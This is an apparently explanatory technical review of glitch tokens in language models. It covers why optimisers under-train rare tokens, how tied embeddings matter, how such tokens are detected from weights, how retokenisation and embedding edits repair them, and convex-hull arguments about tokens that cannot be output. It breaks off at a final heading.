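Kar also trained a small language model on artificial data in which half of the 4,096 vocabulary entries never occurred. With plain gradient descent plus momentum, the average log-probability of the unused entries ended at −13.5 (about one in 700,000). It ended at −27.4 (about one in 800 billion) with Adam at a common setting, and at −20.5 (about one in 800 million) with AdamW, which adds weight decay. These are averages over ordinary contexts, so prompting the model for the token could raise its probability a lot.

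Tokens that do occur, but rarely, have a related problem. When one appears, its large gradient pushes its logit up, but the same gradient also inflates the running average, which shrinks the update. During the long gap before the token's next appearance, the average decays and the small downward updates get relatively larger. Plain gradient descent would settle at a probability equal to the token's frequency, whereas Adam-type methods can settle below it.

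For a simplified version of Adam and evenly spaced occurrences, Kar found the ratio of the final probability to the true frequency:

ρ(κ) = κ / (2(exp(κ/2) − 1)), with κ = (1 − β₂) / (*qB*)

Here *q* is the token's frequency, *B* is the number of tokens in a batch, and β₂ sets how slowly the running average decays. κ measures how long the gaps between the token's occurrences are relative to that decay time. At κ = 1 the token gets 77% of the probability it should have, and at κ = 10 only about 3%. When occurrences were randomly spaced and κ was large, the shortfall was greater than the formula predicts.

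Kar points out that with millions of tokens per batch, κ is above 1 only for extremely rare tokens, but those are the ones that matter here. With β₂ = 0.95 and 4 million tokens per batch, a token that occurs a dozen times in 10 billion has a κ of about 10, and merge leftovers could easily be that rare. Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large language models, since all the experiments were small and synthetic.

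Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk corrected an older explanation of a related effect, in which all the output vectors drift in the same direction. Biś and colleagues had argued in 2021 that this happens because each final state pushes away every vector except the correct one. But the gradients for the whole vocabulary add up to zero, since the probabilities add up to 1:

Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − δᵢₜ) *h* = (1 − 1) *h* = 0

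With plain gradient descent, the average output vector therefore doesn't move. Adam breaks this balance by scaling each row differently. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured Adam's running averages and found them roughly proportional to token frequency. Adam therefore scales up the updates of rare tokens the most, and most of those updates point away from *h*.

The proposed fix, Coupled Adam, uses one shared running average for the whole vocabulary. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, it reduced the ratio of the average vector's length to the vectors' average length from 0.82 to 0.03. It worked less completely in the largest run, with 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens, where the ratio fell from 0.41 to 0.14. Test loss in that run was almost unchanged (2.131 with Adam and 2.129 with Coupled Adam), and on a smaller dataset Coupled Adam did slightly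 worse. The evaluation covered test loss, standard benchmarks and word similarity, but not whether a model can repeat rare tokens.

The drift may be harmless in a model with untied embeddings. Kar notes that adding the same vector to every output row changes all the logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same unless weight decay, rounding or an extra training objective interferes. The shortfall for rare tokens is a separate effect that does change the predictions. Coupled Adam seems to help with both. In Kar's small language model, the rarest tokens got about 7% of their proper probability with Adam and about 84% with Coupled Adam. Plain gradient descent came equally close in the same number of steps.

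### What changes when the embeddings are tied

In a model with tied embeddings, an unused token still gets no gradient from the input side, but its single row gets the full gradient from the output side. This moves its input vector away from its random start, along with the rows of all the other unused tokens, so the first layer receives almost the same vector for each of them. In an untied model, the unused input rows may be very short, but they still point in different directions.

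The output side has more influence on ordinary tokens too. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. They fitted a linear map between the matrices, then measured how closely each token's vectors lined up, with 1 meaning the same direction. The tied matrix scored 0.72 against the untied model's output matrix and 0.53 against its input matrix. The two models had slightly different training data, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia gave a similar result.

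This seems to happen because output gradients are much larger early in training. In the untied OLMo, the input rows still had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with their starting values after 20,000 steps, compared with 0.56 for the output rows. When Lopardo and colleagues scaled up the input gradients in a tied model, the shared matrix became less like an output matrix, which supports the idea that the difference in gradient size is the cause.

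Large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more, now usually have untied embeddings. The Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings.

### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo used these patterns to search 24 open models for under-trained tokens without access to the training data. For untied models, they ranked tokens by the length of their input vectors, since weight decay should shrink the vectors of unused tokens.

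Tied models needed a different measure. Land and Bartolo took entries that were almost certainly unused, such as placeholders reserved for later, and averaged their output vectors to get a reference vector *r*. They then ranked every token by its cosine distance from that reference:

distance(*i*) = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *r*) / (|*u*ᵢ| |*r*|)

A small distance means that the token's vector points in nearly the same direction as the unused ones. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on multilingual tokenisers, applied the same idea by adding dummy tokens that never occurred in training. Far fewer real tokens ended up near the dummies with a tokeniser that used the last 10% of its vocabulary for multi-word entries than with an ordinary one. Chizhov and colleagues also reserved three such tokens, and write that the embeddings of these tokens do not change during training. That can be true of input rows if they are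 separate from the output rows and have no weight decay, but it is not true of output rows, which get a gradient at every step.

A suspicious vector doesn't prove that the model fails, so Land and Bartolo prompted each model with the most suspicious 2% of its vocabulary. One prompt showed a device repeating the token about twenty times. Another imitated an assistant that quotes a phrase before explaining it, and the last simply repeated the token over and over. They let the model generate three tokens after each prompt, and confirmed the target if its highest probability at any point stayed below their 1% threshold. These were some of the results in 2024:

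| Model | Embeddings | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Tied | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | Untied | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 2 7B | Untied | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | Untied | 639 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Untied | 637 | 53 |
| Llama 3 8B | Untied | 2,540 | 556 |
| Llama 3 70B | Untied | 2,540 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Untied | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Command R | Tied | 5,012 | 306 |
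| Command R+ | Tied | 5,012 | 75 |
| Gemma 2B | Tied | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | Tied | 5,117 | 800 |

Qwen1.5 uses an enlarged version of a tokeniser that OpenAI built for its own models, so the mismatch is probably severe. More than 80% of its candidates failed, which suggests that the 2% limit excluded many other tokens that would have failed too. Larger models did better in the Gemma, Command R and Llama 3 families, but not in Llama 2.

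Some closed models that shared a tokeniser with an open model also failed on strings from the lists. Land and Bartolo asked these models to reformat a list of passwords in Python code without changing any of the passwords. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of the strings that the pair had found in open models.

OLMo v1.7 allowed a more direct check because its developers could supply how many times each token occurred in training. Both the input and output measures followed these counts closely across ten orders of magnitude. The tokens with the most suspicious vectors all failed the prompts.

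Neither vector clearly predicted failure better. In OLMo, the input measure led to 175 confirmed tokens and the output measures led to between 177 and 179. In Mistral 7B, the input measure led to 53 and the output measures to between 54 and 63. Correcting for the common drift of the output vectors made no consistent difference.

This near tie is expected from the gradients, because a token that rarely occurs gets both a poor input vector and a poor output vector. Each vector therefore predicts failure, even if only one causes it. The prompts also don't distinguish the two causes, because a fault in either vector could keep the token's probability below 1%.

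Training affects the two vectors differently for tokens that appear in a model's input but never as a prediction target, such as Jamba's start-of-text marker. Its input vector gets a gradient every time the marker appears, but its output vector gets only the downward push.

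## Is the fault in the input embedding?

For many glitch tokens, at least part of the fault seems to lie in the input embedding. Models can repeat most of the strings they failed on if they receive the same text as different token IDs. Rewriting the glitch token's row in the embedding matrix also repairs more than half of the failures. Neither result rules out a second fault on the output side. Older evidence from the positions of the embedding vectors shows only a correlation.

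### Where the vectors of glitch tokens lie

Rumbelow and Watkins measured how far each token's vector lies from the centroid, the average of all the vectors in the embedding matrix.

| Model | Average distance from centroid | Example of a glitch token | Its distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.39 | " TheNitrome" | 1.54 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.84 | " TheNitrome" | 3.32 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0.06 |

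In GPT-2 XL, the tokens nearest the centroid are common words such as " It", " That" and " been". This model repeated about half of the anomalous tokens, while the other two models repeated about a fifth. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore suggested that closeness to the centroid might make a token harder to repeat.

Three models that also differ in size and training are too few to test this, and GPT-2 XL still failed on half of the tokens. Distance doesn't separate odd strings from ordinary ones within GPT-2 small either. "quickShip" is among the tokens nearest the model's centroid, but "isSpecialOrderable", whose token ID is only three higher, is among the farthest.

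Within each of the three models, though, the most extreme odd tokens are all almost the same distance from the centroid. In GPT-J, the nearest ones are all between 0.061 and 0.064 from it. Weight decay would produce this pattern, because rows that have shrunk almost to zero are all about as far from the centroid as zero is. In the GPT-2 models, which have tied embeddings, the output-side gradients could have pushed the unused rows to nearly the same place. That place might be close to the centroid in one model and far from it in another, with little effect on copying.

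A commenter also explained why the same strings kept appearing at the centres of unrelated groups. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a vector near the centroid tends to be a close neighbour of many others (an effect known as hubness), so the strings didn't need to have anything in common with the groups.

When Li and colleagues projected the token vectors of Llama 2 7B Chat onto a plane, most of the glitch tokens also fell into dense groups. They built a search tool that looks for suspicious clusters and tests the tokens in them. Across eight open models, it found 63.20% of the glitch tokens on average, so more than a third were outside the clusters it picked out. Some of the missing tokens may have good vectors, since Li and colleagues also counted as glitch tokens those that a model could repeat but not spell or give the length of.

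When Llama 2 7B Chat failed to repeat a token, 27% of its answers were misspellings of the right string, such as "icheite" for "ichte". In another 30%, the token consisted of symbols and the model returned different symbols. More than half of the wrong answers therefore reflected some information about the original token, which would not be possible if the input vector contained no information about it.

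### Why a short vector can still work

In untied models, the input vectors of unused tokens are often very short, and it is tempting to conclude that the signal is simply too weak. However, most models normalise each vector before the first layer reads it. In its simplest form, for a vector *x* with *d* numbers, this is

norm(*x*) = *x* / √(|*x*|²/*d* + ε)

followed by a learned scale for each dimension. ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is negligible, multiplying *x* by any positive number makes no difference to the result. A row that has shrunk to 5% of its starting length then gives the first layer exactly the same input as before, so its direction matters and its length doesn't.

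Normalization doesn't bring extremely short vectors up to full size. With 4,096 dimensions and an ε of 10⁻⁵, a common setting, a vector of length 1 comes out at 98% of full size, but one of length 0.06 reaches only 28%. GPT-J's glitch tokens may be in this range, if their vectors are about as short as their distances from the centroid suggest.

Length also matters after the first layer. The layer reads a normalised copy, but the residual stream keeps the original vector *e*:

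*x*₁ = *e* + *f*(norm(*e*))

Here *f* stands for everything the first layer adds. If *e* has length 0.06 and the layer adds a vector of length 1, *e* is only a small part of the second layer's input. The token's identity then survives mainly if the added vector encodes it in a usable form.

GPT-2 adds a position vector to the token's embedding before the first layer, so a long position vector could outweigh a short embedding. This can't happen in GPT-J or the Llama models, which encode position inside attention instead.

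A vector's direction can also be a problem. In an untied model, an unused row has a random direction that identifies the token, but the layers have never learned to respond to it. In a tied model, the unused rows are nearly parallel, which makes them hard to tell apart, though they are not identical. Two rows of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 differ by a vector 14% as long as either row.

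We therefore can't tell from the weights alone whether the later layers can use a given vector. A better test is to change the input and see whether the model copies the token.

### Giving the model the same text through other tokens

Retokenisation is one way to do this, if the model can read text in unusual pieces. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the prompts at random into smaller tokens than usual. On average, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. With the prompts split into single characters, the figures fell to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively.

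Base models, which have had no training in following instructions, did much worse. When a prompt was split into single characters, they wrote text like "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues think that base models understand such prompts but treat them as full of misspellings and continue in the same style. Copying a short string seems to be easier. GPT-J, also a base model, repeated all 100 nonsense strings in the 2023 test, most of which must have been split into several tokens.

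In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues used this tolerance to repair glitch tokens in ten models. They first tried deleting the merge rules that create the glitch tokens, so that the tokeniser would leave the parts separate. This fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 40.73% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it broke 9.73% and 6.48% of the normal tokens. For example, the tokeniser needs the merge for "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure" in the usual way. Without it, Qwen3.8-27B received the word in three pieces and failed on it.

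The final method leaves the tokeniser alone and replaces only the IDs of known glitch tokens. It chooses each replacement in advance:

1. It lists sequences of normal tokens that decode to the same bytes as the glitch token.
2. It ranks them by how often the model fails on the individual pieces and on neighbouring pairs, with a small penalty for length, and keeps the best eight that add no more than eight tokens.
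3. It inserts each candidate into three test prompts, which ask the model to repeat, spell and count the characters of the string. A candidate that fails any of them drops out.
4. It scores the rest on 12 other prompts and picks the best.
5. It accepts that sequence only if the model passes four more prompts. Otherwise, the glitch token keeps its original ID.

The score in step 4 is

*U* = *N*_fix / 12 − 2 *N*_reg / *m*₊ − 0.02 Δ / 8

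*N*_fix is the number of prompts the model passes only with the replacement, and *N*_reg is the number it passes only with the original ID. *m*₊ is the total number of prompts it passes with the original ID, and Δ is the number of added tokens. The score has to exceed 0.05.

On a separate final test, the replacements fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens, ranging from 80.50% in Gemma-4-E4B to 91.04% in Llama 3.1 70B. Among tokens the models had failed to repeat, the average was 82.24%.

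The repetition figure is more useful because splitting a string can help a model count its letters even if nothing is wrong with the token. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5% when it received ordinary text as single characters. The 82.24% may underestimate how many strings the models could repeat, since a replacement that helped only with repetition would have failed the spelling or counting prompt in step 3.

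### How much the search contributes

Tang and colleagues compared the full method with simpler, fixed rules that also changed only the glitch tokens' IDs. The fixed rules repaired a much smaller percentage of glitch tokens, as the table shows.

| Replacement | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo one merge step | 38.38 | 41.86 | 43.53 |
| Undo two merge steps | 35.07 | 45.03 | 44.21 |
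| Undo three merge steps | 39.21 | 39.69 | 41.81 |
| Single characters or bytes, no length limit | 47.58 | 51.29 | 53.89 |
| Search within the merge history | 72.41 | 73.82 | 76.53 |
| Full search | 85.00 | 87.50 | 89.00 |

The one-step splits do badly partly because they can give the model another glitch token. " SolidGoldMagikarp" splits into " Solid" and "GoldMagikarp", and GPT-3 couldn't repeat "GoldMagikarp" either. The fixed rules keep such pieces, but the search only allows pieces that passed the original tests.

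The search can also try several alternatives for each token. Suppose each alternative had an independent 42% chance of working, about the rate for one-step splits in Qwen3.8-27B. With three alternatives, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.58³, or about 80%. The actual rate was 85.4% for tokens with one to three alternatives and 98.7% for tokens with more than 50. Alternatives for the same token are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows that trying several could account for much of the gain.

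However, the replacements don't seem to have been chosen because of lucky answers. In Qwen3.8-27B, 89.2% of glitch tokens received a replacement and 87.50% passed the final test, which used new wording, so about 98% of the accepted replacements worked. The high fix rate means that most glitch tokens have at least one spelling the model can handle, but many other spellings of the same string would fail.

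It is less clear how much the behavioural tests in steps 3 and 4 add. The fix rate in Qwen3.8-27B was 71.83% with only one candidate per token, but 85.34% when Tang and colleagues dropped the evaluation of full sequences and relied on the ranking. These results are hard to reconcile if both use the top-ranked candidate.

### What a repaired copy shows

A successful repair shows that the rest of the network can produce the string, but not that it can produce the glitch token. A model that receives "rastructure" in pieces can write the same pieces in its answer, so retokenisation can change the output tokens as well as the input tokens. Tang and colleagues don't report which token IDs the models wrote, so a token with a perfect input vector and a useless output vector could count as repaired.

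Zheng and colleagues found that models usually answer in normal tokenisation even when the prompt is tokenised unusually. If that held for glitch tokens, a repaired model would write the original token, which would show that the token's output vector is not at fault. But if a token almost never appeared in training, the model had little chance to learn to write it, so it seems unlikely to do so for the worst glitch tokens.

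Tasks that require the model to read the token but not write it give better evidence about the input side. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and asked questions about entities whose names contained them. Accuracy rose from 43.7% to 69.3% when they replaced the glitch tokens with other tokens that encoded the same text. In one example, a model took "fortawesome" for a fort-building game, but gave a relevant answer about an icon library after the replacement. A bad output vector can't explain that mistake, because the model didn't need to write the name to answer correctly. The accuracy figures are rough because the grader, another language model (GPT-5.6-Terra), judged only whether each answer was relevant to the entity.

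The researchers also measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens after a glitch token, which were the same with and without the replacement. The prediction loss fell by 3.8% on average, and by 4.4% for the tokens that the method had repaired. The gain is small, but none of it can come from a better score for the glitch token itself. The extra pieces also give the model more positions to compute with, which could help, but Zheng and colleagues found that splitting ordinary text usually made performance worse. The most likely explanation is that the original input vector gave later positions too little information or misled them.

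When the models had to copy a whole sentence of 15 to 25 tokens that included the glitch token, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 65.7%, about as much as on the entity questions. About a third of the copies still failed. Some of these tokens had no replacement, and a longer sentence gives a model more chances to make unrelated errors.

A finding from 2023 also points to the input side. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3's davinci-instruct-beta to repeat "龍喚士", it could output " Dragonbound", but when they asked it to repeat " Dragonbound", it always output "Deity". They recorded a network of glitch tokens that the model produced when asked to repeat other glitch tokens, but not when asked to repeat those tokens themselves. Since the model could produce the string " Dragonbound", the failure seems to come from how it processed the token as input. However, it may have produced the string as several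 smaller tokens, and the text of the answer doesn't show whether it did.

### Rewriting the input vector

Another approach keeps the token ID and changes the vector. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, introduced GlitchEdit, which edits the embedding weights of glitch tokens without any further training. In the version that the *GlitchPatch* experiments used for comparison, the new vector is a mixture of the token's own vector and those of one to ten normal neighbours:

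*e*′ = (1 − α) *e* + α *n*

Here *n* is the neighbours' contribution, and α runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The method keeps the original vector unless an edit improves the model's behaviour.

This comparison is the closest existing test of the input vector alone. On average across the ten models, the edits fixed 58.39% of glitch tokens and 56.1% of those that had failed repetition. They broke only 182 normal tokens across all ten models combined.

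Tied embeddings make the result harder to interpret, because editing the shared row also changes the token's output vector. Tang and colleagues kept the matrices tied in models that tie them. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the models with untied embeddings, where the edits fixed 59.16% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, 65.03% in Llama 3.1 70B and 53.04% in Mistral 7B. Since the output vectors stayed the same, the original input vectors must have contributed to these failures. In the two Gemma 4 models, the edits fixed 66.37% and 51.77%. If those models have tied embeddings, as earlier Gemma models did, tying made no obvious difference to the success rate.

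The recipe also suggests what was wrong with the vectors. If an edit replaced a token's vector entirely with one neighbour's, the model couldn't tell the two tokens apart, so it couldn't repeat both correctly. For the model to repeat the token exactly, the mixture must therefore identify it, either through what remains of its own vector or through the particular combination of neighbours. In the first case, the original vector already identified the token, and adding the neighbours moved it into a region the layers could use. The original problem would then more likely be an unfamiliar direction or too little length than a complete loss of the token's identity. Tang and colleagues don't report which mixtures worked, so this is a guess.

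A failed edit doesn't rule out a fault in the input vector either, because averaging neighbours is a crude way to build a vector for a string like "rastructure", and a better vector might exist that averaging can't produce. As with retokenisation, the method also tries several settings per token, and the model can still write the answer as several smaller tokens.

The 58.39% calls for some caution because it comes from a paper promoting a competing method. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) reported an average repair rate of 86.88% for its own method, which trains small additions to the model's layers, but that method reached only 70.73% in the *GlitchPatch* comparison. The choice of models and the definition of a glitch token can both affect the rate. An unfair comparison is less likely for GlitchEdit, because Tang is the first author of both the GlitchEdit and *GlitchPatch* papers.

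The main result in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* concerns safety instead of copying, so it can't serve as a check. GlitchEdit reduced the average rate of unsafe outputs from 96.36% to 2.87%. *GlitchPatch* reduced the rate from 23.4% to 8.8% in its own safety test, which inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests. The starting rates differ so much that the two tests probably measure quite different things.

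### The tokens that stayed broken

Tang and colleagues found that 1,473 of the 3,681 glitch tokens that retokenisation left unfixed in Qwen3.8-27B had no usable alternative tokenisation. These make up 5.00% of all the model's glitch tokens and are mostly single bytes and other short units that the vocabulary can't divide further. Retokenisation therefore can't test their input vectors. Several of the odd tokens nearest the centroid in GPT-2 small are also single bytes, so the method couldn't test some of the original cases either.

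Another 5.6% had an alternative that scored above zero but not above the 0.05 threshold. These tokens are weak evidence of a fault beyond the input, because their best candidates had already passed one repeating, one spelling and one counting prompt. Lowering the threshold to zero raised the overall fix rate from 87.50% to 90.23%. That leaves just under 5% of the glitch tokens with an available alternative that didn't lead to a repair.

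The output vector could cause some of these remaining failures. A model might read the pieces correctly and try to write the string as its usual single token, but output another token because it scores higher. The split itself can also cause a failure after retokenisation, since "Infrastructure" was a normal token and still failed when it was split into pieces. The answer could also be wrong only because the model miscounted the letters.

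The method doesn't try to repair a token if the model failed all 12 selection prompts with the original ID. Only about 0.1% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens, or roughly 30, were excluded for this reason. The other tokens aren't necessarily mild cases, because some of the prompts are easy to pass by guessing, such as the one about whether a string's length lies within a given range. Still, a token as badly damaged as " SolidGoldMagikarp" would most likely be among those excluded, and the 85.10% doesn't measure how many of those a new input could repair.

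## Is the fault in the unembedding?

A token's output vector can make the token harder to produce, which probably contributes to some failed copies. A stronger claim from 2023, that no internal state could give a glitch token the highest logit, is false for GPT-2 small and has little support elsewhere. Even if the output vector is useless, the model may still be able to copy the string by writing it with smaller tokens.

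### Three claims about a bad output vector

The weakest claim is that another token gets a higher logit even when the final state *h* points in the same direction as the glitch token's output vector. A stronger claim is that the glitch token gets the highest logit for almost no direction of *h*. The strongest is that it does so for no direction, and researchers call such a token unargmaxable.

A model with only two numbers in its final state and four tokens in its vocabulary is enough to show the difference. Suppose that tokens B, C and D have the output vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0), and that token A can have any of three vectors:

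| Output vector of A | Highest logits when *h* equals A's own vector | Directions of *h* in which A wins |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 1) | B 1.20, A 1.04 | 11% |
| (1.01, 0) | A 1.02, B and C 1.01 | 0.3% |
| (0.5, 0) | B and C 0.50, A 0.25 | None |

If A's vector is (0.2, 1), A scores lower than B when *h* points along A's own vector, but it scores highest when *h* is (−0.2, 1), with 0.96 to B's 0.80. If A's vector is (1.01, 0), it lies just beyond the line between B and C, so A scores highest only when *h* falls within a range of directions about one degree wide. If A's vector is (0.5, 0), it lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so A never scores highest.

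An unargmaxable token never gets the highest logit, whether the hidden state points along the token's own unembedding vector or is drawn at random. Failing one of these two tests doesn't imply failing the other. A token can fail to get the highest logit along its own vector but often get it for random states, or get it along its own vector and in almost no other direction.

### Scoring a token against itself

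A commenter on the original SolidGoldMagikarp post tested the mildest claim on GPT-2 small. The test multiplied each token's output vector with every output vector in the vocabulary, including its own, and looked for the highest result. Token *i* fails if some other token *j* satisfies

*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ > |*u*ᵢ|²

If θ is the angle between the two vectors, this is the same as |*u*ⱼ| cos θ > |*u*ᵢ|. A short vector therefore fails if a much longer one points in roughly the same direction.

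Some tokens similar to the original glitch tokens failed. The commenter suggested that this could explain why ChatGPT answered "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". Under this explanation, the unembedding would score "distribute" higher than " SolidGoldMagikarp" even if the layers pointed the final state along the output vector for " SolidGoldMagikarp".

The commenter also predicted that GPT-2 small would fail to repeat certain tokens and would output "pioneer" or "pioneers" instead. The model did fail to repeat them, but with greedy decoding it didn't produce " pione", the start of the predicted word. So the check may help find tokens that GPT-2 can't repeat, but it didn't predict what the model would output instead, and the "distribute" explanation depends on that prediction.

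The answers from OpenAI's other models don't settle whether the fault is in the unembedding. According to the February 2023 thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably answered "distribute", text-davinci-002 reliably answered "disperse", and code-davinci-002 often gave either word. If these related models had similar output vectors, a final state along the " SolidGoldMagikarp" vector should usually have given the same token the highest score in all of them. Two near-synonyms look more like the result of a final state with roughly that meaning, which could come from a fault earlier in the model. But if the two words had close scores, a small change to the weights could also have swapped their order. Somebody in the thread asked how similar the vectors of " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "distribute" were, but only OpenAI could have answered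 that for those models.

The details of the matrix matter here too. GPT-2's final normalisation multiplies each number in the state by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. If *n* is the state before those two operations, the logit is

*z*ᵢ = (γ ⊙ *u*ᵢ) · *n* + β · *u*ᵢ

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The commenter used the rescaled vectors γ ⊙ *u*ᵢ and left out the last term, which is a fixed bonus or penalty for each token. McCormick (2025), who credits the observation to a notebook by Neel Nanda, writes that it is most positive for words such as "the" and "and" and most negative for many word fragments and very rare tokens, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". Leaving it out therefore makes glitch tokens look easier to produce than they are.

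The rescaling also has an unusually large effect on rare tokens. In the comments on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, the first of Rumbelow and Watkins's posts, another reader compared the length of each GPT-2 row before and after rescaling. The two lengths closely matched for most tokens but not for the rarest. Some of these had a tiny output vector and a large penalty, while others had a longer vector and a smaller penalty.

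The test has a more basic problem. As Kar noted, shifting every output vector by the same amount can change which tokens pass, even though it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In the example, A fails at (0.2, 1), but subtracting (0.4, 0) from all four vectors moves it to (−0.2, 1), where it passes with a score of 1.04 to B's 0.88. A failure is conclusive only if no such shift can reverse it, which is true of tokens inside the convex hull of the others.

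### Why a token inside the convex hull cannot win

The convex hull of a set of vectors is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For B, C and D it is a triangle. If A is in the hull of the other tokens, its output vector is a weighted average of theirs:

*u*_A = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *u*ⱼ, with every *a*ⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ *a*ⱼ = 1

Taking the dot product with any final state *h* gives

*z*_A = *u*_A · *h* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ (*u*ⱼ · *h*) = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *z*ⱼ ≤ maxⱼ *z*ⱼ

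A's logit is a weighted average of the other logits, so it can't be higher than the largest of them. It can tie with the largest only if every token with a positive weight has that same logit. If A is strictly inside the hull, it can't tie unless *h* is zero, because a point slightly further in the direction of *h* is still inside the hull and has a higher logit than A, so some token must too.

The proof doesn't depend on what the layers do, so no prompt and no training of the layers alone could make such a token the greedy choice. With random sampling, the token can appear, but its probability must stay below 50% because another token always has more. In the two-dimensional example, A at (0.5, 0) can reach about 25%. Land and Bartolo's 1% threshold is therefore a different test, and neither result implies the other.

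The argument changes if the model has a separate output bias *b*ᵢ for each token, as GPT-J does. For the same weighted average, A's logit becomes

*z*_A = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *z*ⱼ + (*b*_A − Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *b*ⱼ)

A can now win if its own bias is far enough above the weighted average of the other biases. If A at (0.5, 0) gets a bias of 0.1 and the others get none, A wins when *h* is zero and for some states up to a length of 0.2, but loses for every longer state. The final normalisation usually keeps *h* longer than that, so a small bias may let a token win in theory but not in the model.

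A negative bias can instead make it harder for a token outside the hull to win. At (1.01, 0), A is outside the hull of the others, but with a bias of −0.1 it can win only if the final state is longer than 10.

GPT-2's built-in bonus or penalty can't make a token in the hull the top prediction. For token *i* it equals β · *u*ᵢ, so the term in brackets becomes β · (*u*_A − Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *u*ⱼ), which is zero. GPT-J has separate biases, which could make such a token the top prediction.

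### The random-direction experiment

In 2023, an amateur researcher proposed that GPT's unspeakable tokens lie inside the convex hull of the token vectors. Standard software couldn't compute a hull for so many high-dimensional vectors, so the researcher drew 3 million random directions and recorded which of GPT-J's 50,257 tokens had the highest dot product with each.

Across all 3 million draws, 510 tokens (about 1% of the vocabulary) never won. They included " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 85 of the 133 tokens (about 64%) on Rumbelow and Watkins's list. As a control, the researcher replaced GPT-J's vectors with random ones and repeated the test. Every token then won between 16 and 146 times, whereas the most frequent winner with GPT-J's own vectors won 1,760 times.

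This result most likely concerns the wrong matrix. GPT-J uses separate matrices to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, but the write-up doesn't mention a separate unembedding. It calls its vectors "token embeddings" and justifies the test with a formula from the first GPT paper, where one matrix does both. If the vectors were the input embeddings, as this suggests, they play no part in scoring GPT-J's outputs, so the experiment can't show that there are tokens the model is unable to write. The experiment also left out GPT-J's output biases.

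The result may also be weak evidence about the hull, even for the matrix that the researcher used. Subtracting the centroid from every vector doesn't change which token wins. Each token's score for a random direction then follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is the token's distance from the centroid. With GPT-J's average distance of 1.00, the highest of 50,257 typical scores would be a little over 4. At a distance of only 0.06, " SolidGoldMagikarp" would need a score nearly 70 standard deviations above its average to win. It would never win in 3 million draws, even if it were outside the hull.

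The control doesn't separate the effect of position from that of length. Its random vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so their lengths differ by only about 1% and they all get the top score fairly often. This rules out bad luck as the reason for the 510 zeros, but separating the two effects would have required random directions with the lengths of GPT-J's real vectors.

A token with no wins in 3 million draws probably wins in fewer than one in a million directions, but it is not necessarily inside the hull. A single win proves that a token is not inside the hull, and the other 48 listed tokens each won at least once. The proposal therefore fails for more than a third of the list, as the researcher acknowledged.

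Ordinary tokens cause another difficulty. Of the first 93 entries in the vocabulary, which are single letters, digits and punctuation marks, 72 never won. The researcher speculated that the model learns to avoid single characters because the tokeniser usually merges them into longer pieces. That might explain the letters, but there are only 52 upper-case and lower-case letters, so at least 20 of the 72 must be digits or punctuation marks, which language models write all the time.

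### Real final states are not random

Real final states tend to share a direction, and output vectors seem to use it. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) examined models including GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. It found that only a few directions in the output vectors correlate strongly with how probable each token is, and concluded that the probabilities are encoded along a direction common to those vectors. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has almost no component along any direction chosen in advance, so the random test removes most of this effect. A common punctuation mark could therefore often score highest with real states even if it never does with random ones.

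The opposite mistake is also possible and matters more for glitch tokens. With A inside the triangle, D at (−1, 0) has the highest logit for about 35% of random directions. But suppose every state the layers produce has a positive first coordinate. D's logit is then always negative, and at least one of B's and C's is always positive, so D never has the highest logit.

Training should move unused tokens towards a position like D's, because it pushes their output vectors away from the average final state. The researcher who ran the random-direction experiment guessed instead that unused tokens end up in the centre of the cloud, where they can never get the highest score. But training lowers their scores for the states that occur in training, and a vector on the far edge of the cloud does that at least as well as one in the centre. A glitch token could therefore have the highest score in some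 direction that no ordinary prompt reaches.

### Searching for tokens that cannot win

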